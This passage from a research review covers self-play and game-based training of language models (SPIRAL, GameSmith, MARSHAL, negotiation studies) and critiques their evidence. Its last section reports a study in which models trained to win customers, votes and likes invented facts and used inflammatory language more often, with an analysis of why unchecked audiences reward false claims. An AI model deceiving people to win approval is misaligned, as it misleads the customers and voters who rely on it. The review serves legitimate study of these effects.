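A model trained on the sum of both scores averaged 17.5 against a greedy model, which averaged 50.6, because self-play with a generous copy had never taught it to defend itself. Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, which encourages a model to help its partner when its own recent rounds have gone well and to do the opposite when they have gone badly. Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with copies of themselves and 26.2 against greedy models, which averaged 30.0, but two of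 the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

Training against outside partners does not prevent overfitting either. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers against two fixed GPT buyers, then tested them with two new buyers, one GPT and one Claude. On a scale where 1 is the best possible deal and failure to agree carries a penalty of 0.3, the largest seller gained 0.078 from training. One version of the smallest seller, trained with a much higher learning rate, gained 0.050, but mostly against the new GPT buyer. Larger models' bargaining skill may carry over better. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters outperformed much larger ones and kept its advantage against stronger partners not used in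 its training.

Newer models can also learn more from Deal or No Deal than how to finish a game. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the mixed-motive version. Its score rose from 0.583 to 0.656 on a 0-to-1 scale, close to GPT-5.2's 0.663. Before training, the model often gave in as soon as the other player objected, and in one game it settled for a single book that was worth nothing to it. After training, it was more likely to hold on to the items it valued or make a counter-offer.

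This skill hardly transferred to other kinds of bargaining. On five other tasks, including scheduling a meeting and haggling over a price, the model trained on Deal or No Deal gained an average of only 0.005. Transfer was much stronger between similar tasks. Training a model to haggle over Craigslist listings raised its score on a separate price-negotiation task from 0.174 to 0.491.

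## Zero-sum games as training for reasoning in SPIRAL and GameSmith

Training on Deal or No Deal made a model better at that game but hardly helped with other kinds of bargaining. Other researchers report much wider transfer, from small zero-sum games to mathematics and science questions. In an early example, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), one copy of a language model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. The trained models also did better on a broad range of reasoning tests. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) then trained models by self-play on three text games. *GameSmith* added 26 more games and some of the controls that help explain where such gains come from.

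### Three games and one model

SPIRAL uses three two-player games:

- Tic-Tac-Toe.
- Kuhn Poker, a tiny form of poker with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player sees one card and can bet, call or fold.
- Simple Negotiation, in which two players who value wood and gold differently offer each other trades. The player whose holdings grow more in value wins, so a trade that enriches both still brings only one of them closer to winning.

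A single model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. On every turn it writes its reasoning and then its move. Its reward is 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, and it gets no reward before the game ends. The training contains no mathematics problems.

### Why each role needs its own baseline

If a player's final reward in a game is R, the training algorithm changes the network's weights in proportion to

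(R − b) × the sum, over the player's turns, of the gradient of log π(response).

Here π(response) is the probability the model assigned to its response, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that probability fastest. The baseline b is a running average of earlier rewards. After each game, b becomes 0.95 × b + 0.05 × R. SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline for each role in each game, six in total for the three games.

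Suppose the first player in Tic-Tac-Toe wins 70 per cent of games and loses the rest. The first player's average reward is then 0.4 and the second's is −0.4. The table gives R − b, the factor that multiplies the update.

| | First player wins | First player loses | Second player wins | Second player loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A baseline for each role | 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

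With separate baselines, a win by the second player counts for more because it is less expected. Without them, the algorithm would mostly encourage whatever the model wrote as first player and discourage whatever it wrote as second player, even when the moves were good. These errors cancel out over enough games, but they make each update noisier. In this example, separate baselines lower the average squared value of R − b from 1 to 0.84, or to 0.36 if the first player won nine games in ten. A single baseline shared by both players would have little effect because it would stay close to zero.

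When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the noise caused the model's written reasoning to shrink from 3,500 characters to almost nothing after 200 updates, and its average score in mathematics to fall from 35 to 12 per cent. The model still learned to play the game, so competition alone was not enough to improve its mathematics; the model also had to keep writing out its reasoning.

### Gains in mathematics and science

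Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of harder general questions, mostly about science and other academic subjects. The table gives the change in the average score on these eight benchmarks after training on all three games, according to the latest version of the paper.

| Model | Type | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | base model | 10.5 |
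| Qwen3-8B-Base | base model | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | base model | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | trained to follow instructions | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | trained to reason | 1.4 |

Base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, gained much more than the two models that had already received further training.

The first version of the paper focused on Qwen3-4B-Base and reported somewhat different figures. In that version, the DeepSeek model gained 2.0 points, from 59.7 to 61.7. Well over half of the gain came from one 30-question competition test, on which the model's score rose by the equivalent of three correct answers. The next table compares the two versions' results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

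| Test and training | First version: before | after | Latest version: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Kuhn Poker only | 65.8 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| AMC-23, Kuhn Poker only | 50.0 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 61.2 |
| Average of eight, Kuhn Poker only | 33.1 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| Average of eight, all three games | 33.1 | 42.3 | 34.0 | 44.5 |

The average gain changed little, but individual results changed more. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the trained model's score was the same in both versions, but the untrained model's score rose by 7.6 points, so the apparent gain dropped from 10.6 points to 3.0. GameSmith reports a score of 63.2 for the same untrained model on the same problems. Scores for one unchanged model thus vary by ten points depending on how it is tested, about as much as SPIRAL's largest average gain.

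An attempt to repeat the training also gave a weaker result. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's published code. The trained model scored 45 per cent on AMC-23, compared with 50 per cent for the untrained model. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the drop is two answers and could be chance. But 45 per cent is far below the 61.6 per cent that Liu and colleagues report after training on the three games.

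Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach general habits of reasoning. For example, a player who holds the jack in Kuhn Poker and faces a bet can reason that calling is sure to lose two chips while folding loses only one. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. At the start of training, the model calculated expected value in 15 per cent of games and 12 per cent of mathematics answers. By the end, it did so in 78 per cent of games and 28 per cent of answers, and it worked through separate cases in just over 70 per cent of both. Scores rose as these habits became more common, but this does not show that the habits caused the improvement.

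Skills also carried over to other games, though unevenly. Liu and colleagues trained a specialist on each of three games and had the specialists play one another at Pig Dice, a game of chance that none had practised. The poker specialist won 91.7 per cent of its games and the negotiation specialist 1.1 per cent. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a model trained on all three games won an average of 44.9 per cent of games across those three and three new ones, compared with 34.4 per cent for the best specialist and 18.7 per cent for the untrained model.

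### Expert games and fixed opponents

A model can also learn from games by imitating another model's play. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 25,000 records of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, playing against itself. With records from all three games, the average benchmark score rose from 34.0 to 39.7, a gain more than half as large as the gain from self-play. They write that self-play beat imitation on all eight benchmarks, but in their results for the Llama model, imitation scored higher on two.

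They also replaced the model's copy with fixed opponents in Kuhn Poker. Training against an opponent that chose legal moves at random failed completely. A model loses if it makes an illegal move, and this opponent never made one, so the learner could win only by getting the format right on every turn. A learner that got the format right on 80 per cent of turns would get through ten turns without a mistake only 11 per cent of the time. Opponents that were language models sometimes made illegal moves, which gave the learner some early wins.

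Against a fixed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner won no games at first and 62.5 per cent near the end. Its average in mathematics reached about 35, compared with 31 before training and 40 after self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent's habits. In self-play, the model won between 50 and 52 per cent of games against a copy from 16 updates earlier, which they take as a sign that its opponent kept pace. (A model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy.)

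Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, found a similar pattern with a different training method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on records of six games against opponents that ranged from random play to a strong search program. Self-play gave the best results against new opponents and produced the most even mix of good and bad moves to learn from. Against the strongest search program, the model had a win rate of only 5.4 per cent, which left it few good moves to copy. Duplicating the records from a weak search program to match the quantity from self-play made the results worse.

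These comparisons support training against an opponent of about the learner's own strength. They provide little evidence about whether competition matters, because every opponent was a competitor.

### How GameSmith writes and checks new games

Models eventually have nothing left to learn from a small set of games. In Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, two good players always draw. When GameSmith trained four models on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from 7–13 per cent at the start to 25–31 per cent at the end.

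To get more games, *GameSmith* uses GPT-5 in two roles, as a designer and as an engineer:

1. The designer writes the rules of a new game for one of three templates, which cover placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards, and trading resources.
2. The engineer writes only the code specific to that game, such as which moves are legal or which hand wins. Fixed code in the template hands out rewards and hides private information, so a faulty game cannot declare both players the winner.
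3. Automatic tests play the game twice from the same random starting point with one thing changed. Renaming the symbols must not affect who wins, for example, and replacing the opponent's hidden cards must not affect what a player sees.
4. A different model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own program from the same rules without seeing the engineer's. The two programs must agree on the result of every test game.
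5. The system discards duplicates and creates variants of each remaining game with other symbols, altered rules or larger boards.

The designer proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection. With SPIRAL's three games, they form 29 families and 336 variants. In one new game, a player who completes a straight line loses. In another, the ranks of the cards in each hand are added up and divided by a fixed number, and the hand with the larger remainder wins.

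To test the checks, the researchers planted errors in SPIRAL's games, and the checks caught all 30 faulty versions. Only the comparison with the second program caught a reversed winner, because a game that rewards the wrong player is still a consistent zero-sum game. One new trading game had passed the early tests even though every possible trade left at least one player worse off. Sensible players would never trade, so every game would end in a draw, and the researchers added a test for this. They also read the code of ten accepted games and found that eight followed their rules exactly and two deviated slightly.

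### What GameSmith compares

GameSmith first has Qwen3-32B play the new games against itself, then trains a smaller model to reproduce the larger model's reasoning and moves, a step known as distillation. The smaller model then improves by self-play.

Most of the controls concern distillation, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher in all of them. One uses SPIRAL's three games in place of the new ones. Another uses logic puzzles, spatial problems and competition mathematics, and keeps only correct answers. Both have the same amount of text as the new games. A third uses the records from the new games but keeps only the moves, without the reasoning. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

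| Model | Before training | Moves only | Problems that are not games | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games | Self-play added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Training on GameSmith's games worked better than training on SPIRAL's for every model. Variety seems to be the reason, since the average score for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23 when the number of records was fixed. Adding records mattered much less. With all 29 families, about 1,000 records were enough to reach 62.3, and more brought no clear improvement.

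Self-play then added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers had to change SPIRAL's baselines to get this result. A running average for each role in each game works for three games, but a model that trains on hundreds of variants plays each one only a few times. GameSmith's main addition is to combine two estimates:

b = (K × y + 4 × m) / (K + 4).

Here y is the average reward in the K other plays of the same game and role in the current batch, and m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size, fitted to all earlier games. The model plays each variant five times, so K is 4 and the two estimates have equal weight. If a player won three of the other four games and lost one, y is 0.5. If m is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. A separate term adjusts for how good the player's position is at each move. With SPIRAL's baselines on the same games, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only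 from 62.5 to 62.7.

The self-play scores come from selected checkpoints, while the distillation scores come from the end of training, which favours self-play. Selection probably does not explain the whole gain, because in a related run that played each variant once per update, Qwen3-4B-Base finished 2.5 points above its starting score. But the Mistral and GLM models gained only 0.9 and 0.3 points, which selection could explain.

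### Competition, practice or format

The gains could come from competition itself, from practice at multi-step reasoning of any kind, or from learning to answer in the format the tests require.

In GameSmith, distillation on non-game problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 15.3 points, compared with 17.0 for the new games, so about nine tenths of the gain was available without any game. The new games also beat the non-game problems by about three points each on Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B, but did worse by 5.8 points on the Mistral model. In both cases the student was trained on the same larger model's step-by-step reasoning, which probably produced most of the improvement.

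Games seem to be surprisingly good practice for mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on the mathematics tests after training on the new games and 40.6 after training on the non-game data, even though 43 per cent of that data was competition mathematics. The researchers point out that many of the new betting and trading games require arithmetic. If this arithmetic explains the difference, the content of the games is important, and a cooperative game or a puzzle could contain the same arithmetic.

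Results from Feng and colleagues also suggest that practice in reasoning contributes to transfer. They had GPT-4 judge the reasoning in each game and gave extra reward when it deepened, adapted and stayed coherent from turn to turn, whether or not the player won. Without this reward, the model's score fell by 6.7 points (two questions) on a 30-question mathematics competition and by 7.5 points (three questions) on AMC-23. These drops are small, but they suggest that a reward that doesn't depend on winning can produce some of the transfer.

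Among the controls, only moves-only training tests the effect of learning the format. Models trained this way did much worse than untrained models because they stopped reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base answered immediately in 99.9 per cent of cases, and the three larger models often wrote their answers to test questions as if they were game moves. Learning the format without the reasoning is therefore harmful, but this control cannot measure how much a model would gain from learning the format while keeping its own reasoning. A fairer test would reward an untrained model for finishing its reasoning and marking its final answer clearly, whether or not the answer was right.

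There are reasons to expect such a test to find an effect. Self-play in SPIRAL rewards a correct format from the start, since an illegal move loses the game. The largest gains went to base models, which have the most to learn about presenting an answer. Models that could already follow instructions or reason gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points from self-play in SPIRAL, and between 0.3 and 2.8 points in GameSmith after distillation. But these stronger models may also have gained less because they had less room to improve.

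Neither SPIRAL nor GameSmith shows that competition itself caused the gains in reasoning, because neither includes a matched cooperative or single-player condition. SPIRAL compares self-play with imitation, but the two differ in learning method as well as in the presence of an opponent. GameSmith's non-game control covers only distillation, so reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with known answers might have produced gains as large as those from its self-play stage.

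*SAGE* comes closer to a matched condition. In its game, one copy of a model writes a programming or mathematics problem and another tries to solve it. The first copy earns a reward only if it solves its own problem and the second copy fails. Removing the opponent while keeping the automatic checks on answers cut the improvement by 40 to 70 per cent. The opponent evidently helped, but it both made the game competitive and pushed the first copy to write problems just beyond the model's ability. A cooperative partner that chose problems of suitable difficulty might help as much.

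Simple Negotiation would allow a cleaner test, because researchers could give it a common-interest reward, as Liao and colleagues did with Deal or No Deal. Two groups of models could start from the same weights and play for the same number of turns, with one group rewarded for gaining more than the other player and the other for increasing the two players' combined gains. If both groups improved equally at mathematics, the improvement would not depend on competition. The MARSHAL project trains on a cooperative game alongside competitive ones.

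## Adding a cooperative game to the training in MARSHAL

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a language model on two competitive games and a cooperative one, and another copy by the same method on the competitive games alone. This is the most direct test so far of whether a cooperative game adds anything that competitive games do not. They conclude that cooperative games are "a necessary component for generalizing skills to cooperative downstream tasks". Their training as a whole does seem to help, but the evidence for this claim is weak.

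### Three games, with credit for each turn

MARSHAL trains a version of Qwen3-4B that can already reason at length, whereas SPIRAL uses the base model of the same size. The model plays both sides of Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi, a version of Hanabi with only eight cards and a maximum score of 4. Yuan and colleagues reserve a harder game similar to each of these for testing: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em (poker with six cards and two rounds of betting) and Simple Hanabi, which has a third colour and larger hands.

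SPIRAL gives every turn the same credit, based on the final result. In Hanabi, the team scores points during the game, so MARSHAL credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onwards. It then subtracts the average of these sums for the same player. Suppose the team's rewards over a player's three turns are 1, 0 and 1. The sums from each turn onwards are 2, 1 and 1. If that player's average is 1.2, the three turns get credits of 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2. The model also earns small rewards for valid and short answers, while an invalid answer loses 10 points and ends the game.

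The method of assigning credit seems to matter a great deal. The model scored 30.0 out of 100 on Mini Hanabi before training. After training on the same three games, it scored 54.3 with MARSHAL's credit rule and 24.9 with SPIRAL's. SPIRAL's rule had worked in zero-sum games but did not carry over to this cooperative one, at least in the single result that Yuan and colleagues report.

### Arguing and working together

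Yuan and colleagues then placed the trained models in two existing systems that use several agents to answer a question. In Multi-Agent Debate (MAD), one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and both try to convince a judge. In AutoGen, an assistant agent works on the question and another agent replies as the user, until the assistant ends the conversation with an agreed word.

Yuan and colleagues call MAD competitive and AutoGen cooperative. These labels describe only the agents' roles, since both systems are scored by the percentage of final answers that are correct. The table gives the average score over seven sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

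| Games used in training | MAD | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker | 75.24 | 80.34 |
| All three | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Adding Mini Hanabi to the two competitive games raised the average by 0.72 points in MAD and 1.81 in AutoGen. The gain was larger in AutoGen, where agents work together, as the claim predicts. The model trained only on Mini Hanabi was also the weakest of the trained models in MAD.

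Other rows fit the claim badly. In AutoGen, the model trained only on Kuhn Poker scored the same as the one trained only on Mini Hanabi. The model trained on both competitive games, Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, gained 1.20 points over the untrained model without any cooperative game, but it also scored 1.20 points below the model trained on Kuhn Poker alone. If adding Tic-Tac-Toe can lower the average that much for no obvious reason, the 1.81-point rise from adding Mini Hanabi is weak evidence that the cooperative game helped.

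The control also has one fewer game. Yuan and colleagues write that cooperative games do more than add data, but to show this they would have needed to replace Mini Hanabi with a third competitive game. This comparison matters because GameSmith's results suggest that a greater variety of games can improve reasoning by itself.

### A gap of a few questions

More than half of the 1.81-point gap in AutoGen comes from AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The model trained on all three games scored 66.67 per cent and the model trained on two scored 60.00, a difference of two questions. Adding the one-question difference on AMC, a 40-question competition, accounts for almost three quarters of the gap. In MAD, the two models tied on both competitions, and most of the smaller gap comes from a difference of seven questions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

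Differences this small can easily arise by chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines how a model samples its answers. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and varied most on AIME and AMC. A change of that size on AIME alone moves an average of seven tests by 0.7 to 2.1 points, which is about the size of the gap in AutoGen.

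Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests. Yuan and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, and every AIME score they report corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 30, which is consistent with a single attempt at each question.

A higher score in AutoGen could also reflect better mathematics rather than better teamwork. When the models worked alone, training on all three games raised the average from 60.74 to 62.79, a smaller gain than in either system. But Yuan and colleagues used different software to test the models alone, which clearly affected the scores. On one set of algebra questions, the untrained model scored 39.8 per cent alone and 80.7 per cent in MAD. The extra gain in the two systems is therefore not a reliable measure of teamwork.

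### What happened in the games

The game results look more favourable to the claim. Scores run from 0, the worst result observed, to 100, the best possible in theory. The untrained model's scores are converted from raw results in the paper's appendix.

| Test game | Untrained | Tic-Tac-Toe only | Kuhn Poker only | Both | Both and Mini Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 44.4 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
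| Kuhn Poker | 33.1 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 40.1 |
| Mini Hanabi | 30.0 | 50.5 | 45.0 | 24.5 | 54.3 |
| Connect Four | 15.7 | 22.8 | 20.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 38.2 | 43.0 | 63.0 | 30.0 | 54.6 |
| Simple Hanabi | 13.9 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

It is no surprise that training on Mini Hanabi improves Mini Hanabi. But the model that had trained on it also did much better at Simple Hanabi, which it had never played, and at Leduc Hold'em, where it scored 54.6 against 29.98 for the model trained on the two competitive games. Leduc Hold'em is itself a competitive game, so a cooperative game seems to have helped with competition. (The paper's headline gain of 28.7 points on Leduc Hold'em matches the distance from the SPIRAL model. The gain over the untrained model is 16.4.)

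However, the control, which was trained on both Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, did strangely badly. Training on Tic-Tac-Toe alone raised the Mini Hanabi score by about 20 points and training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it by 15, but training on both lowered it by more than 5. The control also did worse than either single-game model on all three games kept for testing. The two games may interfere with each other, but it seems at least as likely that this one training run went badly. In that case, much of the apparent benefit of Mini Hanabi comes from a weak control. The model trained only on Kuhn Poker reached 63.0 on Leduc Hold'em without any cooperative training.

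A model can also do badly at Hanabi without being bad at cooperating, because an overlong or invalid answer forfeits the game and all points scored so far. When Yuan and colleagues stopped rewarding short answers during Tic-Tac-Toe training, the model lost 20.4 per cent of its Mini Hanabi games through overlong answers, up from 9.6 per cent. Its Mini Hanabi score dropped from 50.5 to 38.2.

In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert instead of a copy of itself. It scored zero on Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi, which they take as evidence that self-play is essential for general skill. But the model still solved 86.2 per cent of the MATH500 problems by itself, close to the untrained model's 87.6 per cent. It had probably stopped giving valid moves in games other than poker. A milder form of this problem could explain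 the control's low Hanabi scores, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how the control's games ended.

Luck in the test games matters less for Hanabi than for poker. Yuan and colleagues played 1,000 games per test, which puts the standard error for Mini Hanabi below two points, so the two trained models do differ at that game. In Kuhn Poker, the scale from 0 to 100 covers less than a quarter of a chip per game for each player. At least one chip changes hands in every game, so the standard error is at least about 10 points even after averaging over both players. The gap in Leduc Hold'em is about a quarter of a chip per game, which is small when a player can lose 13 chips in one game.

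The test of credit for each turn is another reason to suspect that training runs vary a lot. Such credit should matter most in Hanabi, where points arrive during play, and least in Kuhn Poker, where chips change hands only at the end. Yet when Yuan and colleagues credited whole games instead, the model trained on Mini Hanabi lost only 2.4 points on that game, while the model trained on Kuhn Poker lost about half its score on Leduc Hold'em, falling from 63.0 to 31.7. The rewards for short answers, which do arrive every turn, may explain part of that drop.

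### Fewer failures between agents

Yuan and colleagues also looked at why MAD gave wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond. They report that failures between agents, such as ignoring what the other had written or drifting away from the task, fell by 11.5 per cent after training on all three games. Failures such as bad formatting or repetition fell by about 7 per cent. This is consistent with the model having learned to pay attention to its partner.

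According to Yuan and colleagues' presentation slides, a language model, DeepSeek R1, sorted the failures. The comparison uses the untrained model as its baseline rather than the model trained on the two competitive games, so it cannot show whether Mini Hanabi caused the difference. It also comes from MAD, whereas the claim about cooperative games concerns AutoGen.

The paper gives one example of how a habit from Hanabi might help in AutoGen. The model trained on Mini Hanabi learned to infer the purpose of a partner's hint. For example, a partner who points out the model's only red card may want the model to play it. In AutoGen, the same model inferred that the assistant might be unsure, because it had given an answer without ending the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but one example isn't enough to show how often the untrained model would have made the same inference.

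### Later tests

The full training also helped in two further tests. Yuan and colleagues repeated it with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose average rose by 2.60 points in MAD and 3.90 in AutoGen. In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) retested the 4-billion-parameter MARSHAL model on the same six games. On their own scoring scale, it scored 77.1 on Mini Hanabi and 65.7 on Simple Hanabi, compared with 58.5 and 55.5 for the untrained model. Neither test included a version trained only on competitive games.

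Training on Hanabi alone can also help with a different cooperative game. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train another version of Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 Hanabi positions, with rewards based on a language model's ratings of the possible moves. They then had ten copies play a guessing game in which each names a number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The players learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. The share of wins rose from 61.0 to 73.0 per cent in one set of 200 games and from 60.5 to 71.5 per cent in another.

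These gains are too large to be explained by luck in the guessing games. The average on the 2025 AIME rose only from 48.7 to 50.0 per cent, so the training seems to have helped with cooperation more than with mathematics. But the model also became slightly better at following instructions, and Ramesh and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a competitive game such as poker, which might have produced the same improvement.

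### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train copies of the same model on two sets of three games. One set would include Mini Hanabi, and the other would replace it with a third competitive game of similar length. Each copy would play the same number of games and receive the same number of updates. Researchers would repeat the training several times for each set, because testing one trained model many times doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

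Estimates of that difference vary. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a spread of 0.3 points over three training runs, about the same as the noise from testing. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of the test. *SD-Search* (2026) calls five runs a modest sample for reinforcement learning.

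Nobody has published the standard deviation between training runs for MARSHAL. If it were 1 point for the seven-test average, about six runs with each set of games would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.8 points at the 5 per cent significance level. If it were 2 points, each set would need about twenty runs. That is a lot of computing for a university group, but feasible for a model this small. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes ten repeated training runs on social games, with tests on games left out of the training.

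Noise from the questions is easier to reduce. *TGRL* (2026) used 16 answers per question, and its scores on AIME and AMC still varied by 1 to 4 points between seeds. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32, and the variation on AIME was about 1 point. Larger sets of questions would help more, because extra answers to the same 30 questions cannot show how a model would do on others.

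The experiment should also pair models from separate training runs, in both Hanabi and AutoGen. All of MARSHAL's Hanabi scores come from a model playing with a copy of itself, so they don't show whether it relies on conventions that only its copy shares. Mixed pairs would show whether the models learned from the cooperative game to work with others or only with copies of themselves.

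## Training models to win customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competitive training changes habits that mathematics scores don't measure, such as honesty. They trained small language models to win customers, votes and "likes", then counted how often the models' messages made things up or used inflammatory language. Both became more common in most of the tests, but many of the increases are small, and the experiment doesn't show that rivalry caused them.

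### Two drafts and twenty readers

The training has three steps:

1. The model reads a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. It writes two drafts of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. Its instructions ask for a persuasive text that stays true to the source.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people with short biographies. Each reads both drafts, comments on them, and picks the one to buy from, vote for or like.
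3. The model trains on the draft that most of the 20 preferred. In a second version of the method, it also learns to predict their comments.

El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 sources in each setting and tested them on another 1,024. The table gives the trained models' win rates against their untrained versions, where 50 per cent is a tie.

| Setting and model | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
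|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8 | 52.4 |

A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for five kinds of violation. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Violation and model | Untrained | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
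|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales: misrepresentation, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections: disinformation, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism, Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections: populism, Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
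| Social media: disinformation, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement, Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement, Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7 per cent rise in misrepresentation. The abstract's election figures come from two different models as well as two training methods.

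### What the checks can detect

The violations are narrower than their names suggest. "Disinformation" means any number that is not in the source, so a false statement without a number is not counted. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely believe. GPT-4o's verdicts matched human judgements on 88 of the 100 messages El and Zou checked. But these included only ten unflagged messages per violation, too few to show whether GPT-4o misses one violation in every 50 messages. Missing that many would roughly double most of the lower rates in the table.

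The small counts are a bigger problem. Misrepresentation rose by 14.0 per cent, from about 23 to 27 of 1,024 pitches, but two independent counts of that size could easily differ by seven through chance. El and Zou's standard deviations come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

They also repeated the experiment with a second audience, which they described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Neither audience had influenced the untrained models, so their rates should have been about the same both times. But the untrained Llama model used populist language in 23.0 per cent of statements in the first experiment and 20.9 per cent in the second, a difference larger than the rise from training in the first experiment. The largest increase from training, in disinformation in Qwen's posts, was 188.6 per cent with the first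 audience but 77.4 per cent with the second. The trained model's rate was 4.79 per cent both times, while the untrained model's rate was 1.66 per cent in the first experiment and 2.70 per cent in the second.

Misrepresentation and populism rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, although these combinations share only four baselines. With the second audience, however, election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, even though the models' win rates rose about as much as with the first.

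### Why false claims can win

The reward depends only on which draft the audience prefers. The simulated customers see the two pitches but not the product description, so they cannot catch a false claim, and they never receive the product. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, contradicting an agreement could make both players lose the deal, and Liao and colleagues saw fewer inconsistent messages after self-play.

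A little arithmetic shows how strongly this selection can act. Suppose a share r of the model's drafts contain an invented number, and such a draft beats one without an invented number with probability w. Among the winning drafts, the share with an invented number is

r² + 2r(1 − r)w.

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts contain an invented number, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. If the audience is indifferent to invented numbers, w is 1/2 and the share stays at r. If the draft with the invented number always wins, the share rises to 2r − r², slightly less than double.

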